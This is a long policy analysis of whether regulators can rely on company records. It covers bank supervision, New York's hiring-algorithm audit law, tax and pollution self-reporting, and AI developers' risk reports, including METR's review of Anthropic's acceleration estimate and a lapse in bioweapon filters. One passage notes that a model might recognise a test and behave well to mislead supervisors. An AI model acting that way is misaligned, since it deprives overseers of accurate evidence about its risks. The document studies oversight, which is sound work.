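This case is good evidence against relying on a completed file, even one an independent adviser has approved. An examiner who had opened the bay and seen the fuel couplings beside the pipe would have had a reason to doubt the rating. But the case is weaker evidence for direct supervision, because the ministry owned the aircraft, employed the mechanics and could inspect any part of any Nimrod whenever it liked. Nobody used that access to test the claims in the file. The records were also more informative than the people who presented them, since anyone who had read BAE's reports would have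 seen that H73 was still open.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable", but make them much shorter. The armed services and their regulator would write them instead of contractors, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because people who set out to prove that an aircraft is safe tend to look for reasons why it is. An AI developer's staff could do the same when they have to explain why a model is safe enough to release.

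He also found that auditors of safety cases tended to check the process rather than the substance. Lord Cullen had heard similar evidence in his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told him that auditors followed paper trails when they should have checked what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### When the examiners have access and still fail

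Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 even though Federal Reserve supervisors had access to its records and staff. The bank had quadrupled in size in a few years. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, compared with about 45% across the industry, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. It had invested much of that money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. It had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

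The bank had more than enough capital under the rules, which did not make it count the losses on those bonds until it sold them. Supervisors are supposed to catch this kind of problem, but Tarullo found that they had concentrated almost entirely on the bank's process for managing its cash needs and paid little attention to whether it could meet them. When the bank's models gave alarming results, managers changed the models' assumptions instead of the bank's practices, and the supervisors did not respond quickly or firmly. On 9 March customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

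The supervisors had therefore made much the same mistake as the auditors in Haddon-Cave's account, despite having far better access. Tarullo thinks such failures will recur, partly because outsiders and a supervisor's own managers may not discover for years that it has been too lenient. A bank that thinks its supervisor is too strict, by contrast, can complain to senior officials or to Congress. Supervisors of AI developers would have the same problem. A developer would object immediately to a delayed release, but a dangerous model that a supervisor had wrongly allowed might cause no visible harm for a long time.

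Politicians can also press supervisors to be lenient. In 2006 American regulators proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many with heavy losses on such loans. A government that wants less supervision can reduce it without changing a published rule. Tarullo calls this "stealth deregulation" and cites recent instructions to examiners to concentrate on financial risks and pay less attention to process. Some of that may be sensible after Silicon Valley Bank's failure, but outsiders can't tell which checks the examiners have stopped making. It is harder for a government to weaken a duty to publish a safety framework without anyone noticing.

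Supervisors' skill also limits what direct supervision can achieve. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by about half between 2001 and 2022, while the largest banks grew much faster and moved into more complicated business. Tarullo doubts that the average supervisor at a large bank can detect hidden risks that the rules fail to contain. AI supervisors would face a similar gap in knowledge and pay. Wills hopes public service and real decision-making power will attract good people, but the AI Office's trouble with hiring suggests they may not be enough.

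Wills accepts that supervisors may become too deferential to the companies they oversee, especially when those companies pay much more. Tarullo is less convinced by the usual explanation, that examiners go easy on a bank because they hope it will hire them. Banks may prefer to hire people who have shown they are rigorous, and some research casts doubt on the theory. Either way, regulators can reduce the risk by moving supervisors between companies, making them wait several years before joining one, and having a single team examine the same question at every company. But frequent moves give supervisors less time to learn how each company works.

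The opposite danger is that supervisors use their discretion arbitrarily or block useful products. Wills thinks a narrow remit and careful design can limit this. Tarullo suggests that where a written banking rule exists, supervisors should stop banks from defeating its purpose but should not quietly make it stricter. That principle would be hard to apply to AI because few rules set an acceptable level of risk. AI supervisors would have to set it themselves, as bank supervisors did in the 1960s, before regulators wrote most of today's banking rules. Companies and voters could reasonably object to officials deciding this case by case, so an elected legislature would probably have to set at least a rough limit first.

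Wills also acknowledges that supervisors who hold companies' secrets would become a target for hackers, and that their duties might expand until they lost sight of the worst risks. He proposes strong security and a mandate limited to the most capable systems. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who can stop frontier AI work, raises problems that bank supervisors face less. A developer could move its work to another country, and a model might recognise a test and plan around it. In that case, even a supervisor with complete access could be misled by the model's good behaviour.

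These failures do not prove that supervision is useless, because outsiders hear about supervisors mainly when a bank collapses and seldom learn about the collapses that supervisors prevented. Tarullo reports that studies of larger groups of banks suggest, on the whole, that supervision has made banking safer. At least one of these studies found that on-site examinations make supervision more effective. He still doubts that it is effective enough, since three of the country's 30 or so largest banks failed within two months.

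### Why examiners still need good records

Supervisors spend much of their time reading, and at large banks most of the work is reviewing reports that the bank has prepared. Even a team of 20 can't read everything that thousands of employees produce. Supervisors therefore depend on the company to collect and summarise information, and a misleading summary can misdirect them, as BAE's presentation did the ministry.

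Records also help people outside the agency judge the supervisors. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve published many of its letters to the bank and the ratings it had given. Tarullo could use them to work out what the examiners had noticed and how slowly they had acted. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervised the other two large banks that failed that spring, published reviews of its own work but kept the original documents confidential.

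## New York City's hiring-algorithm law as a test

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in practice in July 2023, is one of the few AI laws that have been in force long enough for anyone to study their results. It covers software much like the hiring tool and works mainly through documents that employers post online and complaints from applicants. Researchers have counted and analysed the documents and interviewed auditors who produce them. State auditors have also checked how well the city's regulator used them.

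The law places its duties on the employers and employment agencies that deploy hiring algorithms, whereas the EU's AI Act places most of its duties on providers. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) attribute the city's choice partly to its jurisdiction, which lets it regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere.

### What employers must do

An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a job with the employer or the vendor, or a financial stake in either. The employer still hires the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, but it doesn't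 have to send anything to the regulator, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but Wright and colleagues note that the employer can refuse unless another law requires one, for instance to accommodate a disability.

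The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. The law requires employers to publish the audit result but sets no minimum for it, so an employer whose audit reveals severe bias can keep using the tool without breaking this law. Its supporters expected publicity to reduce bias, because applicants would avoid biased employers and employers would demand fairer software.

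### How auditors measure bias

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the hiring tool provider's own test, the ratio for women was 27% ÷ 30%, or 0.9. American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a company can break the law with a higher ratio or justify a lower one. Auditors calculate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but they don't have to examine age or disability.

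The law normally requires auditors to use data from real applications. This is a strength, because the hiring tool's bias showed up only in its live results.

The rules use a different formula for tools that give scores. The auditor finds the median score of all applicants, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides those shares in the same way. The result can look much better than the tool's effect on who gets an interview. For example, if the median score is 55 and employers interview only applicants who score above 70, the formula counts an applicant who scored 60 the same as one who got an interview.

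| | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median of 55 | 510 | 490 | 0.96 |
| Scored above the pass mark of 70 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 |

An auditor who followed the scoring formula would report 0.96, although women were much less likely to get an interview. Before the law took effect, Filippi and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that the formula can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They showed that it could also fail on data from a real recruitment system.

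### How many employers filed

Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search for the documents that 391 employers should have posted if the law covered them. About five months after the law took effect, the students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

For *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for every published audit. By November 2024, they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published an audit. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

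These numbers are very low, but they don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test.

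For example, an employer that interviews everyone who scores above 70 on the hiring tool relies on the score alone, so the law applies. If a second employer bought the same software but had a recruiter read each application and gave her opinion the same weight as the score, it would need neither an audit nor a notice. An applicant would see the same online form at both companies and couldn't tell which one relied on the score alone.

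Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a breach. The employer might use no such tool. Some employers gave up the tools because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. The employer might also have concluded that its tool is exempt, be waiting for an auditor, or have posted the report on an obscure page. But it might instead never have heard of the law, or have commissioned an audit and hidden it.

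Employers have a good reason to hide a bad result. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 gives rejected applicants evidence for a federal discrimination claim, which can cost far more than the city's fine. If it publishes nothing, the city may never learn that it uses the tool. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but the same pattern would appear if only employers with good results published them.

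### What the published audits were worth

Published audits were often difficult to interpret, and some disappeared. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and auditors replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. The researchers saved copies where they could, but one report vanished before they had preserved it properly. An applicant who wanted to challenge a decision from last year might therefore find only this year's audit. The law requires a new audit every year but doesn't require employers to keep old ones online. EU rules, by comparison, require technical documentation to be kept for ten years.

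The content was also incomplete, because many applicants don't state their race or sex and auditors leave them out of the calculation. The effect can be large. In the sample audit that the city published with its rules, the tool selected 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), which gives a ratio of 0.84. These figures exclude 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, and nothing else changed, the ratio would fall below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues conclude that many real tools could fail the four-fifths rule once missing data are taken into account.

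Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. This helps small employers, which may have too few applicants for a useful test, but it can conceal bias at an individual employer. Suppose one employer has 900 male and 900 female applicants, and the tool passes 30% of each. A second employer has 100 of each, and the tool passes 30% of the men and 15% of the women. The second employer's ratio is 0.5, but the combined ratio is 0.95. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports often did not make clear how auditors had combined their data. They also criticised some uses of "test data", which the rules sometimes allow in place of results from real use.

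Two of these researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation with an interest in stricter rules. But they published their data and code, so employers and vendors can check the findings.

In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues studied the law from the auditors' side through interviews, held between July and December 2023, with 16 experts and practitioners who worked with it. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system, partly because industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors also had great difficulty getting data. The employer commissions the audit, but the vendor usually holds the information an auditor needs to understand the software, and Local Law 144 places no duties on the vendor.

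The interviewees disagreed about what makes an auditor legitimate. Some who audited under the law saw their role as helping clients reduce discrimination, although the law requires them only to produce a report. The sample was small, and some auditors with published reports declined to take part. Some of the researchers also belonged to groups that had commented on the city's draft rules. Still, other work supports the complaint that auditors' duties are vague. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different results for the same tool.

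### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified 17 potential violations.

Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. Both work for DCI, a consultancy that conducts bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The 17 violations were only potential ones, and the department declined to investigate them all fully, so it isn't clear how many would have led to a fine.

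The department chose its 32 companies from lists of employers that researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union already knew had published audits. Its review could therefore find problems in published audits but could not identify employers that had failed to publish one. Even among the companies that had published audits, the department missed most of the problems the comptroller's staff found.

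Lack of expertise was probably one reason, but the department didn't use all the help it had. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that officials did not follow the department's own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when deciding whether a company had broken the law. The technology office had agreed to give advice, so the department could have improved its reviews somewhat without hiring anyone.

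Complaints were an even weaker source of information. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from RiskTemplate, a vendor of compliance templates, the department received two in two years. The comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to 311, the city's complaint line. Operators directed only three to the right place. They sent eight to the state labour department and told one caller to complain to the employer. DLA Piper also gives this failure rate of 75%.

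Better call handling would help only people who know they have something to report. An applicant usually learns about a tool from the employer's notice. If the employer illegally sends no notice, the applicant may never know that software made the decision, so the most serious breaches are among the least likely to produce complaints.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The lack of evidence is weak evidence of compliance, because the department had received hardly any complaints and had reviewed only employers that published audits. The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complainants, closer checks of bias audits, more use of the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations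 of the tools.

The department refused, however, to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It might have doubted its powers, since Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no authority to investigate proactively. But Timko and Schmidt report that the comptroller found that proactive enforcement was allowed but rarely used.

### Faults in the law and faults in the records

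A better statute could fix many of these problems while still relying on documents. The city could require employers that use hiring software but consider it exempt to file a signed statement of their reasons. The EU will require something similar of providers that exempt themselves from its high-risk rules. A clerk could then look for companies that had filed neither an audit nor a statement, though finding those that concealed their software would take more work. Gerchick and colleagues recommend standard formats, which would make reports easier to compare, and a central archive, which would make them easier to find and stop employers from overwriting them.

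The city could also set a minimum audit result or require employers to correct serious bias. Illinois addressed discrimination more directly. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions when the effect is discriminatory, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers can't satisfy that rule by publishing a report. Connecticut will require employers to give notice from October 2027 but not to commission bias audits. Applicants who receive an honest notice will learn that a tool exists, but they won't get figures with which to judge it. Connecticut courts may, however, consider an employer's testing when they judge a discrimination claim.

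Other problems would remain under a better law. No filing rule can supply the race of applicants who chose not to state it, although auditors could show how far the missing answers might change the result. An impact ratio also doesn't show why a tool rejects more women, so it would not have revealed the effect of career breaks. And an auditor who depends on a vendor's data can't easily tell what the vendor left out.

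The comptroller's staff found the 16 missed problems largely by reviewing companies that had already published their audits, so the records contained useful evidence that the department had overlooked. This supports the claim that records can show a regulator where to look, but counts against the stronger claim that they can replace capable officials, because officials in New York needed both expertise and a sound procedure just to read them. The low filing rate is weaker evidence about documentation in general, since employers could so easily decide that the law did not apply to them.

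### Changes in 2026

The department has become more active under Sam Levine, whom the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, put in charge in early 2026. Levine previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, and the firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

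These changes could address the staff shortage that the department cited in its reply to the comptroller. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. That could include Local Law 144, but the department has many other duties, and much of its recent work concerns prices and subscriptions. A larger staff also wouldn't change the definition that lets employers exempt themselves. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, which might give the council better grounds for amending Local Law 144.

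The city government has a similar problem with its own AI. A 2026 state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026). A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of tools. That may mean agencies are reporting more fully or simply using more AI, and the city would have to search some agencies' systems to find out which.

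## How accurate self-reports are

To check a report's accuracy, someone has to measure the same thing independently. Economists have done this with tax returns, pollution and bank loans, where an inspector or a later event can supply the true figure. The false pollution readings in Gujarat came from auditors, but studies in Denmark, Norway and Germany tested what people and companies report about themselves. The results ranged from almost complete honesty to large, systematic errors. The reasons they varied help predict which of an AI provider's records deserve trust.

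### Danish tax returns

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The Danish tax authority learns about most income from someone other than the taxpayer, such as an employer that reports the wages it pays. Only the taxpayer reports some kinds of income, such as the cash a self-employed plumber takes from customers. A working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts evasion at 0.3% for income that others also report and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reports. Because others report 95% of all income, Danes evade very little overall.

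| | Kroner out of every 1,000 earned | Share hidden | Kroner hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income that others also report | 950 | 0.3% | 2.9 |
| Income that only the taxpayer reports | 50 | 37% | 18.5 |

On these figures, 5% of the income accounts for nearly 90% of the unreported money. The 37% may be too low because auditors can't find every cash payment, although some of the underreporting was probably honest error.

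The researchers doubt that differences in honesty between, say, plumbers and clerks explain much of the pattern. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the American bureau that published the working paper, attributes the low overall rate of tax evasion more to reporting by third parties than to reluctance to cheat. A clerk who understates her wages contradicts her employer's figure and can expect the tax authority to notice. The employer's figure raises the chance of detection, one of the two deterrents to a false record, without an inspector's visit.

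Kleven and colleagues found that people reported substantially more of their income after the tax authority had audited them. Letters threatening an audit also raised reported income, and they raised it more when they stated a higher chance of an audit.

A second report is much less useful if both parties gain from the same lie. *Collusive Tax Evasion by Employers and Employees*, which used randomly assigned visits to 2,462 Norwegian firms, found evidence that employers and their staff had cooperated to hide pay. With the hiring tool, an employer's records of who got an interview could contradict the provider's test, but a bad result exposes the employer to discrimination claims too, so it may prefer to keep quiet.

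Some facts about frontier developers have an independent source. A cloud company knows roughly how much computing power a developer rented from it, and the owner of a hacked server may discover a break-in before the developer does. But outsiders don't normally have their own copy of a developer's internal test results, or of its estimate of how much AI speeds up its research. They have to rely on the developer to report these accurately, much as a tax agency relies on a plumber to report cash income.

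### Norwegian self-audits

Telle (2013), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, compared self-audits with inspections in a small experiment by Norway's environmental protection agency. The agency randomly chose which firms would audit themselves and which its inspectors would visit. The inspectors found more violations than the self-auditing firms did. Because the assignment was random, the gap probably didn't arise from sending inspectors to worse firms.

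The experiment can't easily show whether firms hid their violations or missed them. Telle called the result "evasive reporting" in a 2012 discussion paper on the same experiment but "under-reporting" in the published article, and the second term fits the evidence better. Managers may miss faults that an inspector who has visited many plants would recognise.

Telle also found that firms complied much better after an audit, but that announcing more frequent audits made no difference. The Danish letters did change behaviour, possibly because stating each taxpayer's chance of an audit was more convincing than a general announcement. The Norwegian experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. In both studies, people reported or behaved better after an official had actually examined them.

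### German banks' risk models

A bank's risk model resembles an AI risk assessment more than a tax return does, because the bank is forecasting a harm that has not happened. Under the simpler rules, regulators fix how much capital a bank must hold against each type of loan. Germany introduced model-based rules in 2007, under which the bank estimates how likely its borrowers are to default and can hold less capital if the estimate is lower.

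Suppose a bank lends €1 billion, and the simple rule requires €80 million of capital. If the bank's own model makes the borrowers look safe enough to cut the requirement by 40%, the bank needs only €48 million. It can use the other €32 million to support more lending, so it gains directly from a favourable forecast.

German banks adopted the new rules at different times, which let Behn, Haselmann and Vig compare loans under both systems. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), they conclude that banks systematically underreported risk, and that those with more to gain did so more. An earlier version of the paper reports that the default rates banks estimated for regulation were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a model predicted that 10 borrowers in 1,000 would default, an error of that size would mean that 15 to 20 actually did.

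Bad luck in forecasting is a poor explanation for the models' underestimates of risk, because honest mistakes should not be larger when banks profit more from them. Banks also charged higher interest on loans made under the model-based rules, which suggests that the staff who priced the loans saw risk that the models had understated. Supervisors had to approve the models before banks could use them, but this did not prevent the underestimates.

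The researchers could detect the error because they could count how many borrowers defaulted. Nobody can test a developer's forecast of catastrophe this way, since a year without a catastrophe is consistent with both a very low risk and a moderate one. But a developer has a similar reason to prefer a low estimate, especially when a higher one would delay a release.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

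METR has made one of the few comparisons between an AI developer's public statement and the private evidence for it. The statement, in a risk report Anthropic published on 14 August 2026, was about how much AI had accelerated the company's research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its production software, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

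The factor of two mattered because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects that overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the acceleration, as opposed to, for example, more computing power.

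In its November review, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", with the private version that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main measures. It thought a public figure of about two would have been more informative than a statement that the figure was below two.

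The public sentence was not false, because it agreed with the company's central estimate, and a company that suspects its estimate is too high can honestly report that it is below two. But Anthropic left out its view that it might already have passed two, so readers would have thought the threshold was further away than the company did. A fine for false statements, such as California's, would probably not apply to a sentence like this.

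Readers did have some warning, since Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks, according to Benzinga. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks were no longer informative because they had become too easy for its models.

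The numbers are also hard to compare because they have different baselines. Benzinga describes Anthropic's claim as a comparison with how fast the research would go without AI. METR compared the company's pace in October 2026 with its earlier pace, found that it had roughly doubled, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI contributed 0.8 of that increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, and the speed-up from AI would be 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. This calculation is rough because AI already gave some help in the earlier period, but it shows that Anthropic's pace could be double its earlier pace and still less than double what it would be without AI.

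METR's own estimate was also uncertain. Brinsa reports that METR's team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 or 3. So the comparison shows that the public report understated Anthropic's doubts, but it can't show exactly how far the figure was from the truth.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, responded in a post, which Brinsa cites from an Associated Press report. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was difficult to determine by how much. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa does not report a reply about the wording of the August statement.

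Anthropic soon changed its position, saying in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic already had. On 10 November the company amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

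### What reviewers could see

METR (2026) had already criticised the same part of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. It found that the company's evidence, which included a weak staff survey, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version in response. In August, the problem was instead how the company described its evidence to the public.

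A reviewer who sees only a company's internal report can find a weak argument, or a doubt that the public version leaves out, but not much else. To find a test that the company ran badly, the reviewer would usually need the underlying data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report for their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not redact anything.

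METR had much more data for its assessment of Anthropic's research, but according to Brinsa it still worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. If Anthropic's staff had recorded a test score wrongly, METR might have repeated the mistake.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists in its contents a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. This is the risk that models such as Claude will pursue aims their developers did not intend. Such a review may find errors in the reasoning, but it is hardly independent.

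Even accurate records can mislead the public if they cover only released products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions and suggests Congress obtain the full assessment.

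### What a disclosure score measures

Outsiders who grade AI developers' documents usually count what the companies disclose, because this requires no access to the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard.

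Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best company's approach to each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
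| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Responsibility and oversight within the company | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column counts only commitments that at least one company has already written, so it can be used to answer competitors that find the standard unrealistic. The largest gap is in internal oversight, where companies could borrow existing practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

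But the scores measure companies' promises, not their safety or truthfulness. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well by clearly defining danger thresholds that are too high to be useful. A company with careful practices that it doesn't describe would score badly. The grading involves some judgement, although several researchers reviewed the scores and published their reasons. The researchers did this work at SaferAI, which had also helped write the third-ranked framework, from the Emirati company G42.

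Companies' rankings depend on what assessors count. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers companies' wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta had written more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind did better on the broader measures. The scores are also becoming outdated, since in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the framework they assessed.

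The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers more subjects, including training data, computing power and how models are used after release. In its 2025 edition, companies scored 40 out of 100 on average, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so greater secrecy may explain only part of the fall.

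A high score on this index means a company has published information, not that anyone has confirmed it. A company could get the same credit for publishing a wrong figure for its training energy as for publishing the right one. Disclosure still helps officials, because it gives them a specific claim that they can dispute.

### Omission, vagueness, error and deception

A misleading report can have several causes, and a rule that corrects one may make another worse.

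Companies sometimes omit information that readers need. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a document on a model's tests and limits), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. xAI also removed specific danger thresholds from its draft framework. Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, but readers would have to compare the final framework with the draft and the test results to discover this. Six other companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework but had not done so by the time of the study.

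Omissions are easiest to spot when a rule states what a company must publish. They are much harder to spot when the company can decide that the rule doesn't apply to it, as the missing audits in New York show.

Officials may learn little from a vague report, even if it contains all the required sections. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant decisions, including whether to pause development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable test for them.

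Some vagueness is reasonable, because developers don't know what their next model will be able to do. But a law that punishes false statements gives companies another reason to be vague, because nobody can easily show that a company has broken a vague promise. Officials who want precise records would therefore have to require precision separately.

An error is an untrue statement that the company believes. The hiring company made one when it treated its bias test as representative of all applicants. Heavier fines would do little to prevent such a mistake, except perhaps by encouraging the company to check its work more carefully.

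A company deceives only if it knows that its report is false or misleading. The evidence about German banks suggests that they knew, because their errors grew with their incentives and their interest rates reflected risks that their models understated. The evidence about AI developers is weaker. METR's criticism was about how informative Anthropic's August statement was, and Stelling and colleagues had no internal documents that could show why xAI removed its thresholds. Neither case proves an intention to deceive.

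This absence of proof is not very reassuring, because proving deception normally requires showing what staff knew when they wrote a report, which may take internal messages or a witness. An outsider who compares public documents will find omissions and vague language much more easily than lies.

### What a company has not noticed

Even an honest company can't report a failure it doesn't know about. Anthropic disclosed a serious example in its August report. The company runs classifiers, programs meant to block its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors between May 2025, when Anthropic introduced these safeguards, and April 2026.

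The gap lasted eleven months, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes it as previously unnoticed. An official who had asked in January 2026 whether the filters were working might therefore have received an honest but wrong answer. The February risk report also came out during this period. After disclosing the gap, Anthropic revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons upward, though still no higher than "low".

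The filters missed 133 million conversations, but most of these probably had nothing to do with weapons, and the figure doesn't measure the resulting harm. Still, the failure affected a basic safeguard at the company with the highest-scoring framework in Stelling and colleagues' study. A promise to use filters would look the same in the framework whether or not the filters were running. Someone who sent a few forbidden questions through the contractors' system might have found the gap quickly.

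Anthropic also deserves some credit for disclosing it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because the company had revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as these, and his view of the company improved somewhat, assuming it was not silently leaving out the worst of them. Officials can't safely make that assumption about every company, but they also shouldn't treat the company that admits the most mistakes as the most dangerous, because a competitor that admits fewer may have looked less carefully.

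Few companies promise to look for dangers they haven't already thought of. All twelve frameworks scored between 0% and 10% on having a process to discover new kinds of risk. Most companies listed two to four kinds, such as hacking and biological weapons, and planned tests for those. If a model causes a problem of another kind, the company may have no test that would reveal it, and therefore nothing to report.

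Incident reports have the same limit. Of the three OpenAI incidents at Hugging Face, RubyGems and the Australian health portal, OpenAI is known to have reported only the Hugging Face one to the EU. Three cases are too few to estimate a reliable reporting rate. Knowing that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident also doesn't tell us whether its account was complete.

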